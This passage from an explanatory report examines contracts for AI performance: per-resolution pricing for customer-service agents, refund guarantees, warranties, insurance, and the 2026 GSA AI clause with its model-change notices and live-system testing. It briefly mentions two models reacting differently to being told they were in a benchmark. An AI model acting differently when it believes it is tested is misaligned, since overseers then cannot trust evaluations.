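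In theory, a customer could reduce the cost of checking almost to zero by making very rare random checks and promising an enormous payment for passing one. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and one of their remedies is to forbid paying more after a detailed check than without one.

A second assumption is that the provider chooses between two known policies, but in practice it can mix them. Under the contract for exactly 25 tasks at about $1,130, the provider earns about $188 whether it uses only Opus or only Sonnet. If it secretly sends half the tasks to each model, it earns about $197. Raising the payment by about 4% removes that advantage, but the provider could also adapt to its results. Once it has 14 successes, the payment is guaranteed, and it can use Sonnet for the remaining tasks. This is riskier when the provider doesn't know when the customer will leave, though after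 a long run of successes it could still risk using Sonnet for a few tasks. The theorem covers a strategy like this only if the customer specifies it in advance as the alternative.

The approach also assumes that the provider responds to money. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that describing AI agents as responding to money partly conflates them with the companies that provide them. The payment has to reach whoever decides which model answers, because offering the reward to the model itself may do nothing. In 240 trials with two models, Su (2026, *Incentive-Responsive Agents*) found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success.

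Velasevic and colleagues assume that the customer can set the payment rule, either alone or together with other customers. Most buyers of hosted models instead accept the provider's standard terms. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues suggest two more plausible settings: a large healthcare company that can negotiate its own payment scheme, or a provider that offers such terms to attract customers.

Even a powerful customer may find the scheme too expensive when the models are nearly equal. The leaderboard's models date from 2025. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows the top three models scoring 96.2% to 97.0% on the full version of the test by September 2026, with the leader costing $1.29 a task. Suppose a provider could save 50 cents a task by switching between two models 0.8 points apart. The one-task payment would be 0.50 / 0.008, or $62.50, about 48 times the cost of the task. Most customers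 would do better to accept the cheaper model and ask for a lower price.

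## Paying per resolved case and insuring accuracy

The anytime contract needs a quality score that both sides trust. Companies that sell AI agents for customer service already charge per success, but most of them judge success more crudely, by whether the customer asked for more help.

Charging this way has an advantage over a guarantee tied to a test set, because payment depends on live work in every month of the contract. Buyers have been slow to adopt it, though. *Outcome-Based Pricing Models* (Mitchell, 2026) cites research by the analyst firm HFS in which 76% of large companies buying customer-service software were open to paying by outcome. As of July 2026, only 5% had such contracts.

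### What Fin counts as a resolution

Fin is an AI agent that answers a company's customers by chat, email and phone. Its maker, Intercom, has renamed itself after the product, and Salesforce agreed in June to buy the company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026).

Fin costs $0.99 per resolution, with at most one charge per conversation. Companies that use it with another supplier's helpdesk software pay $49 a month, which includes the first 50 resolutions. Sher's help page, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, defines a resolution by what the customer does after Fin's last answer. The customer either "confirms the answer was satisfactory" (a confirmed resolution) or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance" (an assumed resolution). On other suppliers' helpdesks, 24 hours of silence counts as an exit.

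So the buyer pays for a customer who simply leaves. Sher confirms that this includes a customer who leaves because the answer was frustrating, unless Fin notices the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Some other cases are less obvious:

- If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge, even in a later billing period.
- If Fin's last message was a question and the customer never replies, there is no charge.
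- If Fin has answered and a member of staff then closes the conversation by hand, the buyer pays.
- If the customer asks for a person, Fin starts collecting details and the customer goes silent, the buyer may still pay. This is hard to square with Sher's statement that a request for a person "at any point" prevents a charge.

Intercom also charges $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the buyer designed to end with a human taking over. Intercom explains that some buyers need a person involved to meet compliance rules. The charge is reasonable, since Fin has done what the buyer asked, but it means a billed "outcome" can be a case that Fin never solved. *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study by Intercom's payments supplier, Stripe, describes a charge only when the customer confirms that the answer worked, but Intercom's current terms are much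 broader.

### The same silence at three other suppliers

| Product | Price per resolution | If the customer goes silent | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Buyer pays | 24 hours |
| Zendesk AI agents | $1.50 | Buyer pays if a language model judges the request resolved | 72 hours |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2.00 | Buyer pays, unless the last feedback was negative | 2 hours by message, 10 minutes by phone |
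| Sierra | Negotiated | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

Zendesk introduced its current rules in May 2026. After a customer has been silent for 72 hours, Zendesk uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the agent met the request. It charges for resolutions that pass, which it calls "verified", but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained". The $1.50 is the list price on AWS Marketplace, and Zendesk refers customers to its sales staff for prices under the new rules.

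In its announcement, Zendesk described the check as independent, but Zendesk runs both the agent and the model that grades it. The grader is also given only the text of the conversation, so it can't detect that a refund the agent promised never arrived. Still, this rule is better for the buyer than relying on the customer's silence alone, and Zendesk lets administrators see the reason for each grade so they can check it.

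Salesforce has been less consistent. In its launch announcement, it promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Salesforce executive Prasad Raje gave Martin the formal rule in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. Salesforce charges for a conversation if it has at least two turns, the customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative, and either that feedback is explicitly positive or the customer did not go on to a human. The buyer therefore pays $2 when a customer closes the tab without giving feedback, though Raje said the company has "no visibility into why or what they do next". According to Mitchell's comparison, Salesforce charges only after the customer says the case is resolved, but Raje's account is more detailed and comes from the seller.

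Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* gives no standard definition of an outcome. The company agrees on criteria with each buyer and "in most cases" charges nothing for an unresolved or escalated conversation. It may bill simple work, such as routing, per conversation regardless of the result.

### A thousand conversations

The next example uses invented numbers. Fin answers 1,000 customers, and this is what they do:

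- 150 confirm that the answer helped. It really did for 140 of them. The other ten find out later that it didn't work, and give up.
- 500 say nothing more. Fin solved the problem for 330 of them. Of the other 170, 30 return to the same conversation, 80 phone or start a new email, and 60 give up.
- 350 ask for a person, or Fin passes them to one.

Fin has solved 470 cases. Under its current terms, Intercom bills for 620, counting the 150 confirmations and the 500 silent customers minus the 30 who came back. The table compares this bill with those under other definitions at the same price. It assumes that a language model checking the silent conversations marks 90% of the solved ones and 30% of the unsolved ones as solved.

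| What the buyer pays for | Cases billed | Bill | Billed but not solved | Solved but not billed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation or silence (Fin's rule) | 620 | $614 | 150 | 0 |
| The same, with no return by any channel for 30 days | 540 | $535 | 70 | 0 |
| Confirmation, or silence that passes a check | 489 | $484 | 52 | 33 |
| Confirmation only | 150 | $149 | 10 | 330 |
| Cases truly solved | 470 | $465 | 0 | 0 |

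Compared with a perfect count, Fin's rule gains the supplier about $149, while a rule that required customers to confirm each resolution would gain the buyer about $317, because most satisfied customers don't bother to confirm. A supplier could hardly accept the confirmation rule at $0.99 per case, since it would need about $4.09 per confirmation to earn as much as it does now.

Because the price can adjust in this way, the definition matters more for the supplier's incentives than for the total bill. Under Fin's rule, the supplier earns the same $0.99 from a customer who gave up as from one who got help. If Fin made human staff harder to reach, and 50 of the 350 customers it would have handed over left silently instead, Intercom would earn another $49.50 and those customers would be worse off. Nothing in the terms suggests that Intercom does this. Fin hands over by default when it detects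 frustration, and Intercom wants buyers to renew. Paying only for confirmed resolutions would create a different problem, because the supplier would have a reason to make Fin pester every customer for confirmation.

The overcharge is also small compared with the cost of the failures. If each of the 80 customers who phone or write again takes $6 of staff time, the buyer spends $480, over three times the overcharge. Cancelling a $0.99 charge wouldn't cover the $6. Paying per success can also favour a cheaper model when customers keep trying until they succeed, as in the anytime contract.

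### Do the customers come back?

Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 76%, and Salesforce says its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. Both companies calculated these figures using their own definitions of a resolution. There seems to be no large independent count of how many billed resolutions were real, so the evidence comes mostly from customers' posts on Intercom's forum.

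In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a customer reports checking 40 tickets that Fin handled over four weeks. Fin marked 16 as resolved, but the customer judged that nine of those weren't. By that count, Fin resolved seven of the 40 tickets, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip), instead of the reported 40%. With only 16 marked tickets, the true share of wrong marks could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%, even if the sample was typical. It probably wasn't, since the customer was annoyed enough to post about it.

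Another thread, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that Intercom cancels the charge when someone reopens the same conversation, but not when they email or phone three days later. This gap costs the buyer the most in the example. Mitchell notes that many contact centres treat a case as resolved only if the customer doesn't call back within 30 days, which is much longer than even Zendesk's 72 hours.

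Customers have asked for better measurement. Osmundsen, in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, asked for a report on people who open a new conversation within a period the buyer chooses. Intercom marked the idea as released in June 2026. The report lets buyers see more of the failures, but it doesn't change what they pay.

Fin's *Was that helpful?*, by Intercom's own researchers, says that detecting resolutions accurately "directly impacts our revenue". Errors can hurt Intercom as well as its customers, because the company loses $0.99 when it misses a "thanks".

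When a buyer disputes a charge, Salesforce offers a report and transcripts to show that it applied its rules correctly. Those records would establish whether the customer asked for a human, but not whether the answer worked. Mansfield, who advises companies negotiating with Salesforce, recommends that the order form include definitions, a way to verify bills, a dispute process, and recourse if the reported rate doesn't match the buyer's experience.

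The buyer could do much of the verification itself by drawing 200 billed conversations at random each month and checking whether the same customer made contact again on any channel in the following 30 days. At five minutes each, this would take about 17 hours. If 24% of billed cases were unsolved, as in the example, the estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points, except that it would miss customers who gave up without telling anyone. Reaching them would take a follow-up survey.

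### Money back, for the first 90 days

Intercom makes two further promises, both advertised with the figure of $1 million, and they work quite differently.

The first is a refund with no performance threshold. Under Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), a new customer who isn't satisfied can cancel within 90 days and recover what it spent on Fin, up to $1 million, if it has used Fin in at least 250 "paid conversations". The offer excludes start-up and promotional plans, later purchases and renewals, and spending on Intercom's other products. Intercom can reject a claim made in bad faith and can withdraw the offer at any time.

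The terms don't define "paid conversations". If the phrase means conversations that led to a charge, the customers with the lowest resolution rates, who have the best reason to want a refund, would need the most conversations to qualify for one. A customer for whom Fin resolves 75% of cases would need about 333 conversations, and one for whom it resolves 25% would need 1,000.

The second promise does have a threshold, a 65% resolution rate, and Fin offers to pay $1 million if it isn't reached. The offer is open to customers in North America and Europe with more than 250,000 conversations a month. They must apply, and at first only those on Intercom's or Zendesk's helpdesk are eligible. If Fin took part in 250,000 conversations and resolved 65%, the customer would pay about $161,000 a month at list price, so $1 million is roughly six months' fees. That is far more than the service credits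 in New York or at the cloud providers.

But a resolution rate that includes assumed resolutions can reach 65% without 65% of the problems being solved. In the example, the rate is 62%, but Fin has solved only 47%. The rate also depends on which conversations are counted. The company recently stopped counting those in which the buyer's own escalation rules kept Fin from answering. In its illustration, Fin was active in 750 conversations, had the chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250. The change raises the rate from 33% to 50% with no more cases solved. Excluding conversations Fin wasn't allowed to answer is fair, but if the guarantee uses the new formula, Fin could meet the 65% target in that illustration with 325 resolutions, or 43% under the old formula. A buyer should therefore write the formula into the contract.

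Smaller suppliers make similar offers. Richpanel's *50% Resolution Guarantee* promises a refund of 30 days' subscription fees if its agents resolve less than half of eligible conversations in the 30 days after launch. Fini (2024) sets the threshold at 90% of eligible queries over 90 days and limits the offer to new customers with more than a million tickets a year and at least 100,000 interactions during those 90 days. The threshold means little until the parties agree on which queries are "eligible", since a supplier could easily reach 90% if the hard ones didn't count.

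Richpanel's *AI resolution rate benchmark 2026* uses a demanding definition, under which a case counts as resolved only if the answer was complete and correct, the AI closed the conversation, no human replied, and the customer didn't reopen it within seven days. A buyer could ask any of these suppliers to use that definition in the guarantee.

Like an acceptance test, these refunds protect the buyer only at the start. If Fin got worse in month ten, the buyer would still pay only for counted resolutions but could no longer claim a refund.

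### Hiring the agent instead of renting the software

Some lawyers want to change the kind of contract as well as the price. A company that hires an outside firm to answer its customers normally gets promises about the quality of the work. These lawyers argue that the buyer should get similar promises if an AI agent does the same job.

Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) sets out how such a contract would work. The contract would define the service as a set of tasks that the supplier completes, instead of access to a platform. It would list what the agent may do alone, such as offer a repair visit, and what it may not do, such as grant a refund. The supplier would also give a workmanship warranty, promising that the agent's work would be professional and diligent by industry standards, as if people had done it.

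The law firm adds numerical targets, for example that the agent processes 99% of invoices correctly against the purchase order and that fewer than 1% of its actions lead to complaints. Missing these targets would trigger service credits. The buyer could also inspect logs of the agent's decisions.

The two kinds of promise cover different failures. A workmanship warranty could help when an agent does something no competent clerk would do, even if its monthly accuracy is fine. It is less useful against an ordinary rise in errors, because careful people also make mistakes and the parties would have to argue about how many are normal. The accuracy target covers that kind of rise. The complaint target is weaker because many failures never lead to a complaint, just as many shootings in New York never lead to a call.

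Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) reports that ready-made agents still come with ordinary software terms. It suggests the supplier could run the agent itself and sell the finished work, or add error rates and turnaround times to the software contract. Where those are hard to measure, the parties could compare costs with past spending. The firm concedes that this comparison wouldn't settle concerns about accuracy, and it wants the time the buyer spends checking the agent's work to count as a cost.

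According to Mayer Brown, some suppliers resist these terms by arguing that AI is too probabilistic for them to promise even that the product will match its documentation. A better argument is that a buyer who builds its own agent from general-purpose tools can cause most of the failures itself. The law firm therefore proposes these terms mainly for agents that the supplier designs and runs. It would also exempt the supplier from third-party claims caused by the buyer's bad data, wrong settings or explicit approval of an action.

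Price may be the biggest obstacle. A supplier that earns $0.99 a case and owes $50 for each serious mistake loses all its revenue once about 2% of cases contain one. An AI agent can also repeat one mistake in thousands of conversations before anyone notices, whereas a tired clerk makes fewer at a time. Suppliers that rent a model would carry this risk alone, because the standard terms for hosted models include no promises about accuracy.

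Sweeney proposes a compromise in which the buyer covers the supplier's costs and ties part of the payment to agreed results. The parties would record a baseline before launch. For an AI support agent, the baseline should include how often customers contacted the company again after human staff handled their cases. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a 15% repeat-contact rate is a failure.

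### Insuring the shortfall

A supplier that can't afford to carry the risk can pay an insurer to carry it. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold cover for poor AI performance since 2018 under the name aiSure. A supplier can use it to back a warranty to its customers. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI models, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that emerged the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. These launches don't show how reliably insurers pay claims.

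Performance cover can pay simply because a measured figure has fallen below an agreed level. Ordinary liability insurance pays when someone makes a claim against the policyholder, and an error such as a misfiled invoice rarely leads to a lawsuit.

Munich Re and Armilla both begin by assessing the model, and the result helps set the guaranteed performance level and the premium. The assessment is useful to a buyer because an insurer that expects to pay for failures has a reason to test thoroughly. But it uses only the cases available before the policy starts, so, like an acceptance test, it doesn't measure how the model performs later. Whether the policy covers later declines depends on how it measures performance after it starts. If the insurer only reruns the original test set, the policy covers declines caused by model updates but not those caused by changes in the buyer's cases.

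Live samples solve that problem, but their scores vary by chance. Suppose a policy pays whenever a quarterly test on 500 fresh invoices shows the invoice system scoring below 90%. A system with a steady true accuracy of 92% would fail about one test in twenty, so the insurer would pay in roughly one year in six for a decline that never happened. The insurer could avoid this by paying only for scores below 87%. But if the true accuracy then fell to 88%, the policy would pay after fewer than one test in four, and the buyer would bear most of the loss even though accuracy was below the promised 90%.

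A gap between the promise and the payment also gives the supplier more reason to maintain the system, since a fully insured supplier knows someone else pays when it gets worse. Insurers usually deal with this moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder and raising the premium after a claim. They have more trouble with shared models, because if hundreds of insured suppliers use the same hosted model, one bad update could cause all of them to claim in the same week.

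Renewal can bring the window problem back even when the insurer samples live work. If the insurer resets the starting level each year, a slow decline may never trigger a payment. AgentSLA's month-to-month drift target has the same problem. Keeping the same minimum at each renewal would prevent this, but the insurer may charge more for it each year or decline to renew.

Before relying on an insured warranty, a buyer needs to check what the policy excludes and who labels the cases. An insurer would presumably exclude changes that the buyer makes and cases unlike those it assessed, such as new kinds of invoice, which are a common reason for accuracy to fall. The labelling matters because each party has a stake in the score. The lower the score, the more the insurer pays and the more the buyer receives. The supplier may prefer a high score to protect its reputation, or a low one if the insurance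 money comes to it. An outside accountant could label the sample without seeing the system's answers.

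## The 2026 US federal clause: notice of model changes and tests on the live system

An insured warranty pays the buyer after accuracy has fallen. A buyer can also ask for notice when the supplier changes the model, and for the right to test the live system. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, now puts both into its AI contracts through clause 552.239-7001. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives the clause's effective date as 19 October 2026.

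### What the clause covers

The clause applies when the government buys a large language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It does not apply if the supplier uses AI only on its own internal systems, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. An agency that bought the invoice system as a language-model product would therefore have these rights, but a government hospital that bought a conventional sepsis score would not.

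GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its own purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that the clause is effectively policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a regulation, and that the rulemaking will include another round of public comment. Contracting officers, who sign for the government, could use the clause from late September and may add it to existing contracts, though its terms could still change.

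Most of the clause protects government data, and only a few of its terms deal with how well the system works. No published account of those terms includes an accuracy figure. According to Will, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions and "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The March 2026 draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), sets no numerical level either.

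So the clause is not a performance guarantee. If the invoice system fell from 93% to 84%, the agency would have to argue about how hard the contractor had tried. GSA had a good reason not to choose a number, since no single one could suit a chatbot, a coding agent and an invoice system. But it could have left a blank for each contracting officer to fill in, as the June draft did for the limit on the supplier's liability.

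### A replacement, day by day

Suppose a contractor runs the invoice system for a federal agency on a model that it developed itself, and plans to replace the model on 1 March 2027. Zava gives the most detailed account of the final clause's terms on model changes. Under those terms, the replacement would go like this:

- **30 January.** The agency should get access to the new model and its documentation, because a major version carries an evaluation period of at least 30 days. But the contractor owes only "reasonable efforts". It might answer that it didn't have enough computing capacity to run both models at once.
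- **14 February.** If the new model is a minor version, access can start as late as this, 15 days before the switch. The March draft defined neither "major" nor "minor", and suppliers choose their own version numbers. The step from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 looks minor, but in peralice's small experiment the two models reacted very differently to being told that they were in a benchmark.
- **1 March.** The contractor switches models. Nothing in Zava's account lets the agency veto the new model or stay on the old one, as the toolkit by Bridge and colleagues would.
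- **20 April.** Accuracy fell from 92% to 86% at the switch, and the contractor's engineers discover it today. The contractor has seven calendar days to notify the agency, counted from "identifying" the change.
- **27 April.** The notice is due. It must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found. The new model has been running for 57 days. At 10,000 invoices a month, it has made about 1,100 more mistakes than the old one would have.

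The word "identifying" weakens this duty the most. A contractor that never measures accuracy never has to report a fall, and careful checking gives a contractor more falls to report. US sales law is stricter with buyers, who must complain within a reasonable time after they discovered or should have discovered a defect. A private contract could apply the same standard to the supplier.

GSA also narrowed the trigger. The June draft covered "any change that materially increases output bias", weakens guardrails or degrades performance. The final clause covers a "material change that materially" does any of these things. A contractor could argue that a small edit to the system's standing instructions isn't a material change, even if it does a lot of damage.

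### What an agency can do in 30 days

Zava recommends running both models on the agency's own cases and comparing acceptable answers, failures, speed and cost per completed task.

This comparison needs much less labelling than an ordinary accuracy test. Staff need to label only the invoices on which the models disagree, because the others can't affect the difference between the models' scores. Suppose the models disagree on 8% of invoices. The old model is right on half of those, the new one on a quarter, and neither on the rest, so the new model is two percentage points worse. With the same 5% and 80% standards as in the sepsis example, the agency needs about 930 invoices to detect that difference, but has to label only about 75 of them. At three minutes each, that takes less than four hours.

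An agency that has kept the old model's answers can compare them with the new model's without running the old model again. But this comparison won't show whether either model reaches 90%. To find that out, the agency has to label a random sample of all the invoices, including those on which the models agree.

Thirty days is plenty of time for this, but it may not be enough for an agent whose jobs take weeks or a system whose mistakes are discovered only months later.

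### When another company retires the model

Many federal contractors build their products on a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which decides when to retire it. In these cases, the clause requires the contractor to tell the agency about the retirement within five business days of receiving the developer's notice. The contractor must also make "best efforts" to provide access to the successor model as soon as it becomes available.

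The retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how the timing would work for an agency whose contract already included the clause:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until retirement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Anthropic tells developers the retirement date | 61 |
| 7 October | Last day for the contractor to tell the agency | 54 |
| 31 October | Last day to begin a 30-day evaluation | 30 |
| 30 November | Anthropic retires the model | 0 |

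If the contractor acted quickly, the agency would have more than three weeks to spare. But the contractor may first have to adapt its software to the new model and get any security approval the government requires. If that took until 16 November, the agency would have 14 days to test. The contractor might still have met its duty, because Zava mentions no minimum evaluation period for this case.

Lawyers generally treat "best efforts" as more demanding than "reasonable efforts", although US courts often draw no clear line between them. Both phrases describe how hard the contractor must try, without giving the agency a fixed number of days. Zava suggests asking to see the developer's original notice alongside the contractor's migration plan, which would at least show whether the contractor caused the delay.

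The contractor may have nothing to pass on if the developer changes a model without announcing it, or without knowing that the change has done harm, as happened with Claude in August 2025.

### Tests on the system that staff use

The government's right to run its own tests is probably the most useful term for catching a fall in accuracy. The agency can run automated benchmarks on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users, which would expose a substitution like the one with Llama 4.

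GSA's March draft described the right to test in more detail. The government could test at any time and did not have to disclose its test cases or methods. The draft also classed the test cases as government data, which contractors were prohibited from using to train models. A contractor that trained on the agency's test cases would therefore have breached the contract, though the agency would struggle to prove it, as with any hosted service.

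Under the March version, the contractor "must provide tools and interfaces" for automated testing, but GSA weakened this in the final clause, which requires only best efforts to provide them. Zava sensibly recommends trying the test connection during the pilot.

The agency needs to exercise this right because other parts of the drafts made it hard for the contractor to see how well the system was performing. Both the March and June drafts required contractors to regularly evaluate the system's outputs against verified sources, but excluded its answers to the government from that requirement. They also restricted people on the contractor's side from reading government data. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the June draft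 didn't settle whether staff could review answers for accuracy.

Will reports that the final clause allows more access for technical support and maintenance, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Such limits are reasonable for sensitive data, but they probably make a contractor slower to identify a fall in accuracy, as Anthropic's privacy rules did. The seven days begin only when the contractor identifies the fall.

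The June draft also let the government export its interaction history in a standard format, so an agency could score a random sample of finished invoices instead of staging a test. The agency should export the history before the contract ends, because the contractor must then delete the government's data.

The clause could also help reveal a secret switch to a cheaper model. For AI agents, the contractor must provide a summary of recorded steps, including model routing decisions, which identify the model that handled a request. In the March draft, this was a minimum requirement for any system with intermediate steps. According to Zava, the final version applies only "to the extent" that the system performs and records those functions, although the contractor may have to work on developing a missing capability. Because the records come from the contractor, they would reveal a careless substitution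 more easily than a dishonest one.

### The right to stop

If a test goes badly, the government can suspend use of the model "at any time". The clause doesn't qualify this right with wording about efforts, and the agency doesn't have to prove that accuracy has fallen.

How much a suspension helps depends on what the agency can use instead. If the old model is no longer available and no other supplier is ready, staff have to sort the invoices by hand. Suspension cuts the contractor's income if the agency pays for each invoice sorted, but may cost the contractor nothing if the agency has paid a flat annual fee in advance. The March draft included a similar right but did not provide for any refund or reduction in fees.

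If a suspension costs the contractor one month's fee of $20,000, the agency would need at least a 50% chance each month of catching a switch that saves $10,000 to deter it, as in the earlier inspection example. The agency would therefore have to test often.

If the government ends the contract for cause, the contractor owes the reasonable costs of taking the system out of service, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $240,000 order, that is at most $60,000.

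### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA circulated a first draft in January 2026 and a revised one in March, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the March draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic. It gave the government a licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) records that GSA dropped the broad licence in June. GSA made further changes in response to more than 75 comments on the June draft.

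| Term | March | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI of any kind | Language models that process government data | Language-model products that the government buys |
| Truthful answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure them | Contractor "must ensure" them | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Model makers and other outside providers | Contractor responsible for their compliance | Due diligence in choosing and overseeing them | Best efforts to vet AI subcontractors |
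| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system | No limit | Limit left blank | At most 25% of the affected order |

Some changes were unfavourable to suppliers. GSA made the duty on truthfulness stricter in June before relaxing it, and broadened the right to suspend in the final version.

The June draft also required 30 days' written notice before any planned model replacement. Zava's account of the final clause doesn't mention this requirement, so an agency that wants advance notice should check that its contract includes it.

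### What suppliers objected to

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that contractors can't make model developers warn them of changes. The big developers sell on standard terms that they don't negotiate, and a contractor often learns of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. The coalition asked GSA to limit the notice duties to what a contractor knew or could reasonably discover from the developer's disclosures.

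This argument is strong against requiring advance notice of someone else's decision, and the five-day rule for upstream retirements largely answers it. It is weaker against requiring contractors to report a fall in quality afterwards, because a contractor can detect a large fall without the developer's help by rerunning a saved set of invoices. If the duty covered only what developers disclose, no contractor would have a reason to run this check.

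The coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those it accepts. That looks like a better way to get early notice, since the government has far more bargaining power than a single contractor. But it would work only if the developers agreed.

The coalition objected that the June draft made contractors liable for a limit of the technology, because no current language model can be truthful in every answer. It was right that no contractor could keep an absolute promise of accuracy, but GSA replaced that promise with one that is hard to test. A contractor could instead promise a percentage of accurate answers on a defined task, which the parties can check by labelling a sample.

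Other suppliers worried more about open models, whose makers may have no contract with anyone who uses them. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, said it would be unworkable to require contractors to pass the clause's terms on to developers of open-weight models. Nvidia argued that duties should depend on who handles the data instead of who made the model. The final clause moved toward this position by requiring contractors to pass its terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

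### Reactions to the final version

Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). These principles come from a 2025 executive order and require models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Tillipman said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually.

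Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause leaves unclear. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, called the final version a better balance but thought officials could still use its language on accuracy and objectivity to pressure a supplier.

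Their concern is political, but it is also a reason to state a level of performance. The government chooses what to test, has no published pass mark and can suspend use at any time, so a contractor can't know what score is good enough. If the order set a target of 90% on a random sample of invoices, the agency could enforce it and the contractor would know when it was safe from a complaint about accuracy.

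### The White House memorandum on buying AI

Agencies already have instructions that point towards such targets. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend money, issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which applies to new solicitations from October 2025. It encourages performance-based buying, in which the agency specifies the results it wants and how it will measure them. It also encourages agencies to test products before choosing one and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

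M-25-22 also sets no accuracy level, and its instructions are for agencies, not suppliers. But it complements GSA's clause, because an agency could put the 90% target in its order, in keeping with performance-based buying, and use its rights under the clause to test the live system against that target. Without a target in the order, the agency would have test results but no agreed standard to compare them with.

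### European clauses and the AI Act

Public buyers in the European Union can choose to use model contract clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version follows the requirements of the EU's AI Act, including those on accuracy, but it is a template, so the parties have to agree on the metric and the level themselves.

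Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. This goes further than GSA's clause because it gives the buyer a figure. But the provider calculates that figure, and it may not hold for the buyer's own cases, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan.

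Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. This rule requires the provider to look for problems, whereas GSA's notice duty begins only when the contractor has identified one. But the purpose of Article 72 is to check that the system still complies with the Act. The buyer gets a service credit for a fall in accuracy only if its contract provides one.

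These duties cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices, but almost certainly not a system that sorts invoices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied them from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028, so a buyer should check which date governs its system before relying on either article.
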